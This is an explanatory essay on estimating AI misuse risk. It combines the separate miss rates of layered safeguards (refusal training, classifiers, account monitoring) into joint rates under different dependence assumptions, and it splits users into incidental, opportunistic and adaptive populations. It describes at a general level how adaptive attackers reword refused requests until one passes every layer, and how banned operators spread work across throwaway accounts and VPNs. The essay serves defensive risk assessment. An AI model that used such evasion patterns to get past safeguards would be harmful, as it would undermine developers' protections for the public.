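# Estimating AI misuse risk with separate user populations and separate dependence assumptions

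## What a misuse estimate for layered safeguards has to answer

A person misuses an AI system by using it for their own harmful purpose, whether or not the system malfunctions. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the system may simply follow the user's instructions, and its help changes what the user can accomplish. Developers who want to offer a capable model to the public add safeguards to keep users from getting hazardous answers. A misuse estimate quantifies the harm that these users still cause despite these safeguards, in deaths or dollars per year.

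A misuse estimate needs more than test results for the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes two problems: choosing a measure of safeguard strength, and finding the threshold on that measure that corresponds to a given level of risk. A test in which testers got past a filter on 5% of their tries resolves neither, because it doesn't show who will try to get past the filter in practice or what they could do with the model's answer.

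*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of safeguards for a hypothetical developer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. An input classifier, which is a separate program, screens each request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier reviews the request and answer together before the answer reaches the user. Account monitoring works over a longer period, with repeated suspicious requests leading to a suspension, then a warning, then a ban. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Each of these safeguards is a layer, one of several that a harmful request must pass.

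Most quantitative treatments of misuse share one skeleton:

expected loss = how often people try × probability that a try gets through × harm when it does

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, uses the three factors in exactly this form. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the yearly number of attack attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then sum the results across kinds of attack. Clymer and colleagues also start from attempts, success and damage, but they let the chance of success depend on how long a person is willing to work, so safeguards enter the calculation as extra hours of work.

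The estimate depends on the unit being counted. Clymer and colleagues count an "attempt" as a novice spending more than two weeks on a harmful project, whereas classifier tests give results per request. Counting hazardous requests keeps the middle factor close to what developers can measure, but the harm term must then account for how many answers a serious attack requires.

### From separate miss rates to a joint one

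A layer's miss rate, q, is the probability that it fails to stop a hazardous request, meaning one whose full answer could contribute to serious harm, whoever sends it. The joint miss rate, J, is the probability that every layer fails on the same hazardous request, and it is the middle term in the loss formula. Engineers have long used the same quantities. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, defines q as the probability that a barrier fails on demand, given that the situation requires it. That condition keeps harmless requests, such as one for a bread recipe, out of the denominator, because letting them through is not a failure and doesn't show how well a filter stops hazardous ones.

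As an invented example, suppose one layer misses 10% of hazardous requests and another misses 5%. Out of 1,000 such requests, the first layer misses 100 and the second misses 50, but these rates don't determine how many requests both layers miss. If the layers fail independently, the second layer misses 5% of the 100 requests that got past the first, so 5 requests pass and J is 10% × 5% = 0.5%. If all 50 of the second layer's misses are among the first layer's 100, then 50 requests pass and J is 5%. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, no requests pass and J is 0%.

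For any two layers the separate rates confine J to a range:

max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(q₁, q₂)

The upper limit is the smaller of the two rates because a request that passes both layers must pass the stricter one, and only 50 requests did that. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for safeguards against catastrophic misuse, proves the general case by showing that the event "every layer misses" lies inside the event "this layer misses" for any layer. The lower limit is zero until the two rates add up to more than 100%. If the layers missed 70% and 60% of requests, at least 30% would get past both, because the rates add up to 130%. These limits are called Fréchet bounds, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that both are attainable for any number of components, so nobody can narrow the range without further information.

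Combining separate miss rates into a single J therefore requires a dependence assumption. J is the product of the rates under independence and the smallest rate under worst-case dependence.

| Separate miss rates | J under independence | J under worst-case dependence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| 10%, 10% and 5% | 0.05% | 5% | 100 |
| 1% and 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

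The ratio between the two estimates of J carries over unchanged to expected loss, since J is one factor in a product. It also grows as safeguards improve. With two layers, it equals one divided by the larger miss rate, so if a developer lowers both miss rates to 1%, the system is far safer under either assumption, but the two estimates differ by a factor of 100. A third layer widens the gap further, because every added layer lowers J under independence, while under worst-case dependence a new layer lowers J only if its miss rate is lower than all the others.

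### The case for layers, and the objection from shared failure

Engineers call the stacking of safeguards defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue for it by comparing one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, and harm requires all ten to fail, the chance of harm is one in ten billion, a hundred million times lower than with the single technique. The approach is appealing because nobody has a single technique reliable enough for catastrophic stakes. Dung and Mai cite Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) as an example of a developer invoking the principle for misuse in particular.

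The objection uses the same ten techniques. If they always fail together, the chance of harm is 10%, the same as with any one of them alone and ten times the chance with the single good technique. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that layers are universally recommended but hardly anyone says how much protection a layer adds. That depends on how many of the requests missed by the other layers it stops, which can't be determined from its own miss rate.

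Dung and Mai then asked how far actual alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) fail under the same conditions. They judged whether each of seven techniques might fail under each of seven conditions. They found that the three techniques easiest to adopt, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, share almost all their failure conditions. They attributed this to a common training pipeline. Six of the seven techniques might fail if a model extends its training to new situations in dangerous ways. But training models by debate and intervening on a model's internal representations could each work under most of the conditions where the other fails, at least in theory.

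This is a table of judgements, which its authors call highly exploratory, and a shared failure condition does not give the probability of joint failure. The table also concerns keeping models to their developers' intentions rather than keeping hazardous answers away from users. It therefore supplies no value of J for a misuse stack. Its explanation that safeguards built the same way tend to fail in the same places does still apply.

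Layers of misuse safeguards can fail together for many reasons. Eslamimehr names shared training data, base models, definitions of what counts as a violation, and infrastructure. Clymer and colleagues' safety case contains an example, probably an unintended one. Its hypothetical developer retrains both the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer what it should refuse. This is sensible maintenance, but both layers then learn from the same pool of attacks, so an attack that nobody has reported is missing from the training of both.

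Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports a similar problem in a seven-layer set of AI jailbreak defences, where misses were positively correlated in every pair of layers that the experimenters could measure.

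A small shared weakness is enough to make the joint miss rate much higher than the product of the layers' separate miss rates. Sakharov illustrates this for two barriers by adding a common cause that defeats both at once. Suppose a common fault disables both layers on 1% of hazardous requests, and on the other 99% they miss 10% and 5% independently. The joint miss rate is then 1% + 99% × 0.5%, or about 1.5%. That is about three times the 0.5% that independence alone would give, and two-thirds of it comes from a fault that barely affects either layer's own test results.

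### One assumption for everybody

A developer with miss rates of 10% and 5% still has to estimate J. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, which deals with the reliability of AI agents built from several components, explains that assuming independence gives a figure that errs in the unsafe direction, while the assumption-free limit is correct but too weak to use. Srivastava advises keeping the whole range unless someone has demonstrated independence. That is honest, but a range from 0 to 5% is little help to someone deciding whether to release a model.

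In misuse the two errors fall on different people, which makes the problem more tractable than it looks. Someone who asks a hazardous question without looking for trouble hasn't chosen the wording to get past a safeguard. If an odd phrase happens to slip by the refusal training, the output classifier, which examines the answer as well as the question, still has a fair chance of catching it. Some topics are presumably hard for both layers, so the product of the two layers' miss rates is unlikely to be exactly right, but it is a reasonable first guess. Assuming worst-case dependence for this person would make the refusal training, the weaker layer, look worthless, because J would be 5% with or without it.

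An attacker who adapts rewords the request after every refusal and keeps whatever works. The requests that end up doing harm come from this search for inputs that pass every layer, so the layers' misses coincide. If the layers miss 10% and 5% of requests, assuming independence implies that 5 in 1,000 get through, but the separate rates allow up to 50. Even 50 may be too low, because rates measured on ordinary requests need not hold for requests that somebody has worked on. Srivastava warns that misuse results hold only for the effort and the system version that the testers used.

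A compromise joint miss rate of 2% for everybody would underrate the safeguards against the first person and overrate them against the second, who is likely to do much more damage with an answer. The solution is to estimate J separately for each population, meaning a group of users within which miss rates, joint failure and harm are roughly uniform.

An estimate can start with three populations. The incidental population consists of people with no harmful aim, such as a nurse checking which medicines are lethal in combination, a novelist, or a chemistry student reading beyond the syllabus. They aren't misusing anything, but they belong in the estimate because the same layers handle their requests and because a developer's count of hazardous traffic includes them, perhaps in large numbers. The opportunistic population wants something harmful but puts little effort into getting it. An opportunist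 asks, perhaps tries a trick seen online, and gives up. The adaptive population consists of attackers who watch how the safeguards respond and adjust. These populations aren't sharply separated, and an opportunist who comes back better prepared the next day may now belong in the adaptive one. Each population gets its own dependence assumption and counts in the total according to its share of hazardous requests and the harm it can do.

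### Where the parts come from

The parts of the estimate mostly come from older work. Failure on demand and the common-cause correction come from reliability engineering, and the bounds on J are standard probability theory. Epidemiologists and survey statisticians have methods for estimating the size of a small group from a sample when the test for membership makes mistakes, and anyone looking for attackers in a traffic log has the same problem. The expected-harm part comes from recent AI risk modelling. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a six-step procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine worked models of AI-assisted cyberattack and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now.

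Nobody seems to have published an AI misuse estimate that combines all of these parts. Repeated searches of the preprint literature in late 2026 found none, though they would miss companies' internal estimates and much else outside the preprint servers. Anterola and colleagues come closest. They sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled to state-backed, and compute expected harm for each kind of attack, but they model safeguards as a multiplier on exposure that depends on how the developer releases the system, and they neglect correlation between the stages of an attack. Clymer and colleagues connect safeguard tests to expected harm in more detail, but only for novices. Eslamimehr treats dependence between layers carefully but does not include population shares. Srivastava includes both the misuse product and the bounds on joint failure, but does not divide users into populations,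 and states that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically.

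## The model, and why pooling populations misleads

The estimate computes the loss from each population separately and adds the results:

R = N × Σ πₖ × Jₖ × Lₖ

R is the expected loss per year, and N is the number of hazardous requests the system receives per year. The sum is over the populations, indexed by k. The share πₖ is the fraction of hazardous requests that population k sends, so the shares add up to 1. Jₖ is the joint miss rate, the fraction of population k's hazardous requests that pass every layer. Lₖ is the expected harm from one of the requests that pass. Most of these lead to nothing, even when the sender means harm, so Lₖ averages over many harmless outcomes and a few terrible ones.

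This is the familiar product of attempts, success and harm, written once for each population, and only J depends on a dependence assumption.

The figures below are invented. They describe a system with two layers, refusal training and an output classifier, that receives 1,000,000 hazardous requests a year. Losses are in arbitrary units, where 1 is the expected harm when an incidental user's request passes.

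| Population | Share π | Miss rates q | Dependence assumption | J | L | Passes per year | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental | 0.989 | 0.10 and 0.05 | Independence | 0.005 | 1 | 4,945 | 4,945 |
| Opportunistic | 0.010 | 0.20 and 0.10 | Partly dependent | 0.036 | 50 | 360 | 18,000 |
| Adaptive | 0.001 | 0.60 and 0.40 | Worst case | 0.4 | 5,000 | 400 | 2,000,000 |
| All | 1 | | | | | 5,705 | 2,022,945 |

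For the incidental population, J is the product of the two miss rates, and for the adaptive population, it is the smaller of the two. For the opportunistic population, J would be 0.02 under independence and 0.10 under worst-case dependence, and the example sets it a fifth of the way from the first value to the second.

The expected loss is 2.02 per hazardous request. About 99% of it comes from the adaptive population, which sends one hazardous request in a thousand. Incidental users account for 4,945 of the 5,705 passes (87%) but only about 0.2% of the loss. Halving the joint miss rate for incidental users would therefore cut passes by 43% but expected loss by only about 0.1%.

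### Averaging before multiplying

Suppose the developer pools the populations and uses one average for each quantity. Across all hazardous requests, the first layer misses 10.15% and the second misses 5.085%. Both figures are close to the incidental rates because nearly all the requests are incidental. The average loss, again weighted by share, is 0.989 × 1 + 0.010 × 50 + 0.001 × 5,000, or 6.49.

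Under independence, the pooled joint miss rate is 10.15% × 5.085%, or about 0.52%. Multiplying by 6.49 gives an expected loss of 0.033 per request, which is 60 times too low. If the developer instead assumes the worst dependence that the pooled rates allow, the joint miss rate rises to 5.085% and the expected loss to 0.33, which is still six times too low.

The bound itself holds, since the true joint miss rate across all requests is 5,705 in a million, or 0.57%, far below the 5.085% that the bound permits. The mistake is multiplying by 6.49, which treats passed requests as a random sample of all hazardous requests. Adaptive attackers pass 40% of the time and incidental users 0.5% of the time, so the requests that pass are much more dangerous on average than the requests that arrive. The average loss per passed request is 2,022,945 ÷ 5,705, or about 355.

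Measuring the layers more accurately can't fix this. The exact pooled joint miss rate, 0.57%, already accounts for all dependence between the layers. But even if the developer knew it, multiplying it by the average loss over all requests would give 0.037, which is wrong by a factor of 55.

The same thing can happen within a single population. If the more capable adaptive attackers also pass more often, L has to be the average harm over the requests that pass, because an average over all adaptive attackers would be too low.

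### How mixing populations creates correlation

Pooling also distorts the joint miss rate, even when the layers fail independently within each population. In a second invented case, two groups send 1,000 requests each. Each layer misses 10% of the first group's requests and 70% of the second group's, independently within each group. Then 10 of the first group's requests and 490 of the second group's get past both layers, so the joint miss rate is 500 out of 2,000, or 0.25.

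In the pooled data, the two layers' failures are correlated, even though neither layer influences the other and they have no fault in common. Each layer misses 40% of requests, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both will miss 16%, but both miss 25%. This happens because seven out of eight requests that get past the first layer come from the second group. The second layer misses 62.5% of the requests that get past the first, compared with 40% of all requests.

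The general result takes a few lines of algebra. For population k, write the joint miss rate as

Jₖ = q₁ₖ × q₂ₖ + cₖ

where cₖ is the covariance of the two layers' misses within the population, which is zero under independence. Averaging over populations by share gives the pooled joint miss rate:

J̄ = Σ πₖ q₁ₖ q₂ₖ + Σ πₖ cₖ

Now let q̄₁ and q̄₂ be the pooled miss rates. The covariance of the miss rates between populations is Σ πₖ (q₁ₖ − q̄₁)(q₂ₖ − q̄₂), and multiplying out the brackets reduces it to Σ πₖ q₁ₖ q₂ₖ − q̄₁ q̄₂. Substituting this into the line above gives

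J̄ − q̄₁ q̄₂ = Σ πₖ (q₁ₖ − q̄₁)(q₂ₖ − q̄₂) + Σ πₖ cₖ

The left side is the amount by which the pooled joint miss rate exceeds the product of the pooled rates. The right side adds the covariance between populations to the average covariance within them. In the two-group case, both layers' miss rates are 0.3 below their average in one group and 0.3 above it in the other, so the first term is 0.09. The second term is zero, so the sum equals the gap between 0.16 and 0.25.

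Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, derive the same decomposition for two programs that run side by side, with inputs divided into classes. They point out that the classes need not depend on the inputs. An assessor could sort a power plant's demands by day shift and night shift, so two identical demands could fall into different classes. Similarly, a nurse and a poisoner may type the same question but belong to different user populations.

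The same algebra, with J and L in place of the two miss rates, gives the error from the previous calculation. The expected loss per request is the pooled joint miss rate times the average loss, plus the covariance of J and L across populations. In the main example, these terms are 0.037 and 1.986, so the pooled estimate, which omits the covariance, leaves out nearly all of the risk.

There is some evidence that pooling unlike cases produces correlation between real AI safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven defences on 100 harmful requests. As a control, they ran the same attack twice against a model with no added defences. Success in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62, because some requests were easier to get past the model than others. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the association among pairs of defences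 that didn't include the guard classifier, and about half that share on a second model with stronger safety training. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, which covers safeguards that screen the actions of AI agents, attributes between 32% and 62% of the correlation between AI judges to difficulty, depending on how one measures difficulty and defines a miss. Both studies grouped requests, not users, so they support the mechanism but don't give a figure for populations.

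### Counting the same difference twice

It is natural to summarise dependence in one number and carry it from one calculation to the next. The usual number is φ, the correlation between two layers' misses:

φ = (J − q₁q₂) ÷ √(q₁(1 − q₁) q₂(1 − q₂))

Solving for J gives the joint miss rate in terms of the two miss rates and φ, which is the form Alotaibi and Ahmed use. φ is 0 under independence and can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. For the adaptive population, with miss rates of 0.6 and 0.4, worst-case dependence gives a φ of 0.67.

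In the pooled two-group data, φ is 0.09 ÷ 0.24, or 0.375. Suppose the developer correctly splits the groups but keeps this φ because it came from a real measurement. The first group's joint miss rate becomes 0.01 + 0.375 × 0.09, about 0.044, and the second group's becomes 0.49 + 0.375 × 0.21, about 0.569. Their average is 0.306, but the true value is 0.25 because φ is zero within each group. Keeping the pooled φ counts the difference between the groups twice, once in their separate miss rates and again in φ.

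So a φ measured on mixed data should be used only with pooled miss rates, and a φ for one population has to be measured on that population. Mixing the two made the estimate too high in the two-group case, but it can also make it too low, so a developer can't rely on the error as a safety margin. In the main example, the pooled joint miss rate is 0.5705% and the product of the pooled rates is 0.5161%, so φ across all traffic is only 0.008. In a sample of 10,000 hazardous requests, chance alone typically moves φ by about 0.01, so the developer would probably conclude that the layers fail independently. That is correct for 99% of the traffic, but φ is 0.67 for adaptive attackers, who are too few to raise the pooled value much. Using 0.008 for every population would give a total of 1.23 per request, about 40% below the 2.02 in the table.

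A pooled miss rate can be just as unrepresentative. The rule-based filter in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions overall, but 6.1% in the largest of three test collections and 52.9% in the smallest, whose subject matter the rules hadn't been written for. No attacker was adapting to the filter in either collection, so the gap comes from the mix of cases alone.

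### Coincident failure in software

Reliability engineers worked out this mathematics in the 1980s for safety systems that run two programs written by separate teams, in the hope that the programs won't share mistakes. They wanted to know whether they could multiply the two failure probabilities to get the probability that both programs fail. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers who could have written a program to the given specification. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the proportion of these programmers whose program would fail on x.

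If one draws two programs from this population at random, they fail independently on any fixed input, with joint probability θ(x)². The inputs in actual use vary, however, and averaging over them gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the result under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs, which can't be negative. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the programs fail independently overall only if θ is the same for every input, apart from inputs that never occur. Programs written by two teams that never communicate will still tend to fail together, because some inputs are hard for everybody.

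They also treat the case in which inputs fall into a finite number of classes, each with its own weight and failure probability. If the classes are populations, this is the two-group example, with an average θ of 0.4 and a variance of 0.09. Earlier work had tried to repair the independence assumption with a single correlation factor. They used a whole function instead because they doubted that one number could capture a probability of joint failure that varies from input to input.

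Littlewood and colleagues show how large the effect can be with a small contrived example that has five possible inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure, and the other four cause failures in 10% to 70% of programs. A single program then fails 0.58% of the time, and a pair of programs fails together 0.37% of the time. Assuming independence would give 0.0034%, about 110 times too low. As in the misuse example, a rare and difficult 1% of cases causes all the failures, and averaging over all cases hides this.

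A hardware version of the model is even closer to the case of user populations. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, describes work by Hughes in which a component's failure probability varies with its operating environment. If one of two pumps in an emergency cooling system has failed to start, the environment is probably harsh, so the other pump is more likely than usual to fail. In the extreme case, every pump fails in 10% of environments and none fails in the rest, so the second pump adds no protection. The second layer of a safeguard stack would likewise add no protection if both layers always failed against attackers and never failed against anyone else.

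*Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) shows how much difference mixing can make when the miss rates within the mixture are known only roughly. It considers two programs with the same θ and still assumes independence on each fixed input. For a given average failure rate, the joint rate is highest when the mixture contains only the easiest and the hardest inputs. The two-group example is such a mixture, so no other mix of miss rates between 0.1 and 0.7 with an average of 0.4 could give a joint rate above 0.25. If the lowest rate is unknown, the joint rate is at most the average rate times the highest, here 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

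They also bound the joint rate when only k, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, is known. As long as the average rate is not too high, the joint rate is at most (k + 1)² ÷ 4k times the rate under independence. In a collection of about 3,000 programs for a simple mathematical problem, k was 2.25, so the joint rate could be at most about 17% higher than under independence. If k were 100, it could be about 25 times higher. The error from pooling can therefore be large when the populations differ greatly. For misuse, where one population is working to defeat the safeguards, a large difference is much more likely than a small one.

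### When the layers have different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model an input that is hard for one program is equally hard for the other, because both come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this restriction. They let the two teams work by different methods, so that each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

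P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, and the two methods then fail together less often than independence would predict.

Suppose two safeguard layers screen requests from two equal populations. The first layer misses 90% of the first population's requests and 10% of the second's, while the second layer misses 10% and 90%. Each layer misses half of all requests, so assuming independence in the pooled data would give a joint miss rate of 0.25. If the layers are instead independent within each population, the true rate is only 0.09 and the pooled φ is −0.64, because each layer catches most of the requests that the other misses.

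It would be unwise to count on a negative correlation. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation in two sets of experimental data, according to a review by Littlewood and colleagues. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs, and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the reviewers call rather contrived. Detecting the negative correlation took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, far more than any real project would have.

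Giving the two layers different information doesn't guarantee independent failures either. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, consider a reactor protection system with one channel that reads temperature and another that reads pressure. They conclude that even these channels' failures will probably be positively correlated, because difficult situations tend to be difficult for both. The same caution applies to an input classifier and an output classifier, which also look at different things.

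*Builder, Defender, Breaker* states that the covariance can't be negative if a common difficulty drives both failure rates and neither rate falls as that difficulty rises. The main example meets this condition because both layers' miss rates rise from the incidental to the opportunistic population, and again to the adaptive one. One would expect this pattern if requests are hard to stop mainly because of the effort put into them.

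### Separate and pooled worst cases

Opposite weaknesses also matter for a developer who refuses to assume independence anywhere. Such a developer has two ways to calculate a worst case for the joint miss rate. One is to take the smaller miss rate within each population and average the results by share. The other is to pool the miss rates first and then take the smaller one. The separate calculation never gives the higher figure:

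Σ πₖ min(q₁ₖ, q₂ₖ) ≤ min(q̄₁, q̄₂)

In every population, the smaller of the two miss rates is at most the first layer's rate, so its average over populations is at most q̄₁. The average is likewise at most q̄₂, so it can't exceed the smaller of q̄₁ and q̄₂. The separate bound is strictly lower exactly when no single layer has, or ties for, the lowest miss rate in every population. The same argument works for any number of layers.

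With the opposite weaknesses above, the smaller miss rate is 0.1 in both populations, so the separate worst case is 0.1. The pooled worst case is 0.5, which would require both layers to miss the same half of all requests. That can't happen here, because in each population one of the layers stops 90% of requests.

In the main example, the output classifier is the stronger layer for all three populations, so the separate and pooled bounds on the joint miss rate are both 5.085%. Splitting the users helps only when each population's bound is multiplied by its own loss figure. Worst-case dependence in every population then gives a total of 2.10 per request, which is an upper limit on the expected loss if the shares, miss rates and loss figures are right. The 0.33 from the pooled calculation is not an upper limit. A developer who knew the shares and losses but had only pooled miss rates would have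 to allow for every adaptive and opportunistic request being among the 5.085% that pass, and the limit would then be 5.54.

Independence within every population gives the other end of the range, 1.21. Littlewood and colleagues recommend this kind of sum as a limit on the reliability an assessor may claim for a pair of programs, since some variation in difficulty will remain inside each class and raise the joint failure rate. With the populations separated, the most and least favourable of these assumptions differ by a factor of 1.7, whereas pooling under independence was wrong by a factor of 60. The range is narrow because both layers are weak against the population that matters most. If each layer missed only 1% of adaptive requests and the other figures in the table were unchanged, the two totals would differ by a factor of about ten.

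## Dividing users and requests into populations

The running example began with three populations already defined, each with a share, two miss rates and a loss figure. A developer starting from a traffic log has to decide what to count and which differences between users justify separate populations.

### Requests, accounts and campaigns

The loss formula uses the number of hazardous requests, so each population's share must be a share of requests. Other units are easy to use by mistake because developers ban accounts and their investigators describe campaigns, which are coordinated efforts by one person or organisation towards one aim.

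Suppose in the invented example each attacker's account sends 20 hazardous requests a year and every other account sends one. The 1,000 adaptive requests then come from 50 accounts, and the other 999,000 requests come from 999,000 accounts. Attackers hold about 1 in 20,000 accounts but send 1 in 1,000 of the hazardous requests. If the developer mistakenly used the account share in the formula, the calculated expected loss would fall from 2.02 per request to about 0.12.

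J also depends on whether it is measured per request or per answer the attacker wants. An adaptive request passes both layers 40% of the time. An attacker who makes five independent tries for one particular answer therefore gets it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). Real tries aren't independent, because some answers may be unobtainable however the attacker words the request, and because attackers learn from refusals. Still, a joint miss rate that looks reassuring per request can be more than twice as high per wanted answer.

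Harm is most naturally measured per campaign. An attack that needs ten answers may cause no harm with nine, so the harm assigned to a single answer is an average. For example, the adaptive population's L of 5,000 per passed request could describe campaigns that each collect 80 passed requests and cause 400,000 units of expected harm. Any of the three units works as long as N, π, J and L all use the same one. Requests are still the convenient unit for J, and campaigns are a good starting point for estimating L.

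The account is the weakest of the three. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) describes a malware developer who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation to make one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned it. Counting by account would record this developer as many people with one programming question each.

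### What one company can see of an attacker

OpenAI's reports on the networks it bans show how poorly accounts can correspond to attackers. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. The scam used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, whose own software sent requests to the model. Many of the requests were for ordinary office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A few workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice, but such clear evidence of intent is rare.

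The same report describes the reverse case, in which OpenAI learned about an operation with at least hundreds of staff through a single account. OpenAI linked the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 this user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user also claimed that colleagues had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

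In a log this looks like one refused request followed by some editing. The refusal counts as a success for the safeguards, but the attacker ran the campaign anyway. So L for a planning request that passes should include only the harm the answer adds beyond what the attacker could have done without it.

Other cases show the same gaps. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. One cluster was connected to a wider network on X whose posts didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the company banned a Russian cluster in August that was promoting a supposed Israeli think tank. The operators wrote promotional posts with ChatGPT, but the think tank's articles came from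 elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled were copies of real academics' work.

Sometimes two companies each hold part of one attacker's traffic. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted an actor that Anthropic had also described in its own report. Each company would then underestimate the attacker's persistence from its own log, and adding the two companies' counts would count the attacker twice.

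These are cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish, and most concern propaganda or fraud, not mass-casualty attacks. They also lack the counts that an estimate needs. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the Russian and Iranian operations it reported in October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The reports therefore show that attackers spread their work over accounts and providers, but not how often. A developer can group accounts into campaigns when evidence links them. The resulting count is a rough upper limit on the number of attackers behind those accounts, because one attacker's accounts are counted as separate attackers if the developer can't link them.

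### Which differences deserve a split

Five traits are the usual candidates for dividing users. Intent mainly changes L, since a nurse and a poisoner who type the same question face the same filters. Skill raises J and usually L as well, because a capable person is better at both getting an answer and using it. Persistence matters most when the unit is the campaign, as the five tries illustrate. Knowledge of the safeguards especially affects joint failure, because a user who has never heard of the output classifier can't plan for it. The access tier, the level of permission the developer has granted, determines which layers apply to a request.

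A user's resources outside the system can matter just as much. In one of OpenAI's cases, a single prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them posted by six different accounts on X. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and the least-viewed had 57. OpenAI thought the most likely explanation was the difference in followers, since the first account had over 600,000 and the second had 827.

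Splitting on every trait would produce dozens of populations, most of them nearly empty. Whether a split is worth making depends on how far it moves the total. Suppose a population contains two groups, and the first sends a fraction a of its requests. The developer knows the population's true joint miss rate and multiplies it by an average L over all its requests, passed or not. The result is too low, per request from that population, by

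a(1 − a)(J₁ − J₂)(L₁ − L₂)

This is the covariance from the pooled calculation, written for two groups. It is zero if the groups have the same J or the same L, so a difference in only one of them is no reason to split.

Two invented cases show how the test works. Suppose a fifth of the requests in the opportunistic population come from people who try a trick they saw online, with a J of 0.10 and an L of 150, and the rest have a J of 0.02 and an L of 25. The averages are still 0.036 and 50, as in the table. Merging the groups loses 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.08 × 125, or 1.6 per opportunistic request, which is nearly as much as the 1.8 calculated from the averages. But opportunists send only 1% of hazardous requests, so splitting them would raise the total by just 0.016, from 2.02 to 2.04, which is too little to justify the extra work.

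Now suppose that a tenth of adaptive requests come from organised teams with a J of 0.85 and an L of 23,000, while the rest have a J of 0.35 and an L of 3,000. The averages again match the table, at 0.4 and 5,000. Merging the two groups lowers the estimate by 900 per adaptive request, or 0.9 per hazardous request, giving a total of 2.0 when the true total is 2.9. This split is worth making, even though the organised teams send only one in 10,000 hazardous requests.

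A developer who has to calculate J from the layers' separate miss rates has a second reason to separate the groups, because mixing them can make the layers' misses correlated even if the groups share the same L.

The amount of test data limits how finely users and requests can be divided. If a layer misses none of n test requests, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 300 requests, that upper bound is about 1%. If the same 300 requests are split evenly among ten populations, the bound for each population rises to about 10%. Joint misses are rarer than single ones, so estimating J requires more data.

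A developer should stop dividing when the next population would have too few cases to support an estimate. A tiny but dangerous group should be kept as one undivided population and given deliberately pessimistic values, because merging it into a large harmless group would hide its losses in the average. Paid testers can also supply data on J for attackers who hardly appear in the traffic, but the attackers' share has to come from the traffic itself.

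### A safety case with a single population

The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, shows what an estimate looks like before any split. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one models a single kind of attacker, the novice, who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its unit is the attempt, a project of more than two weeks, and the risk is

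R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

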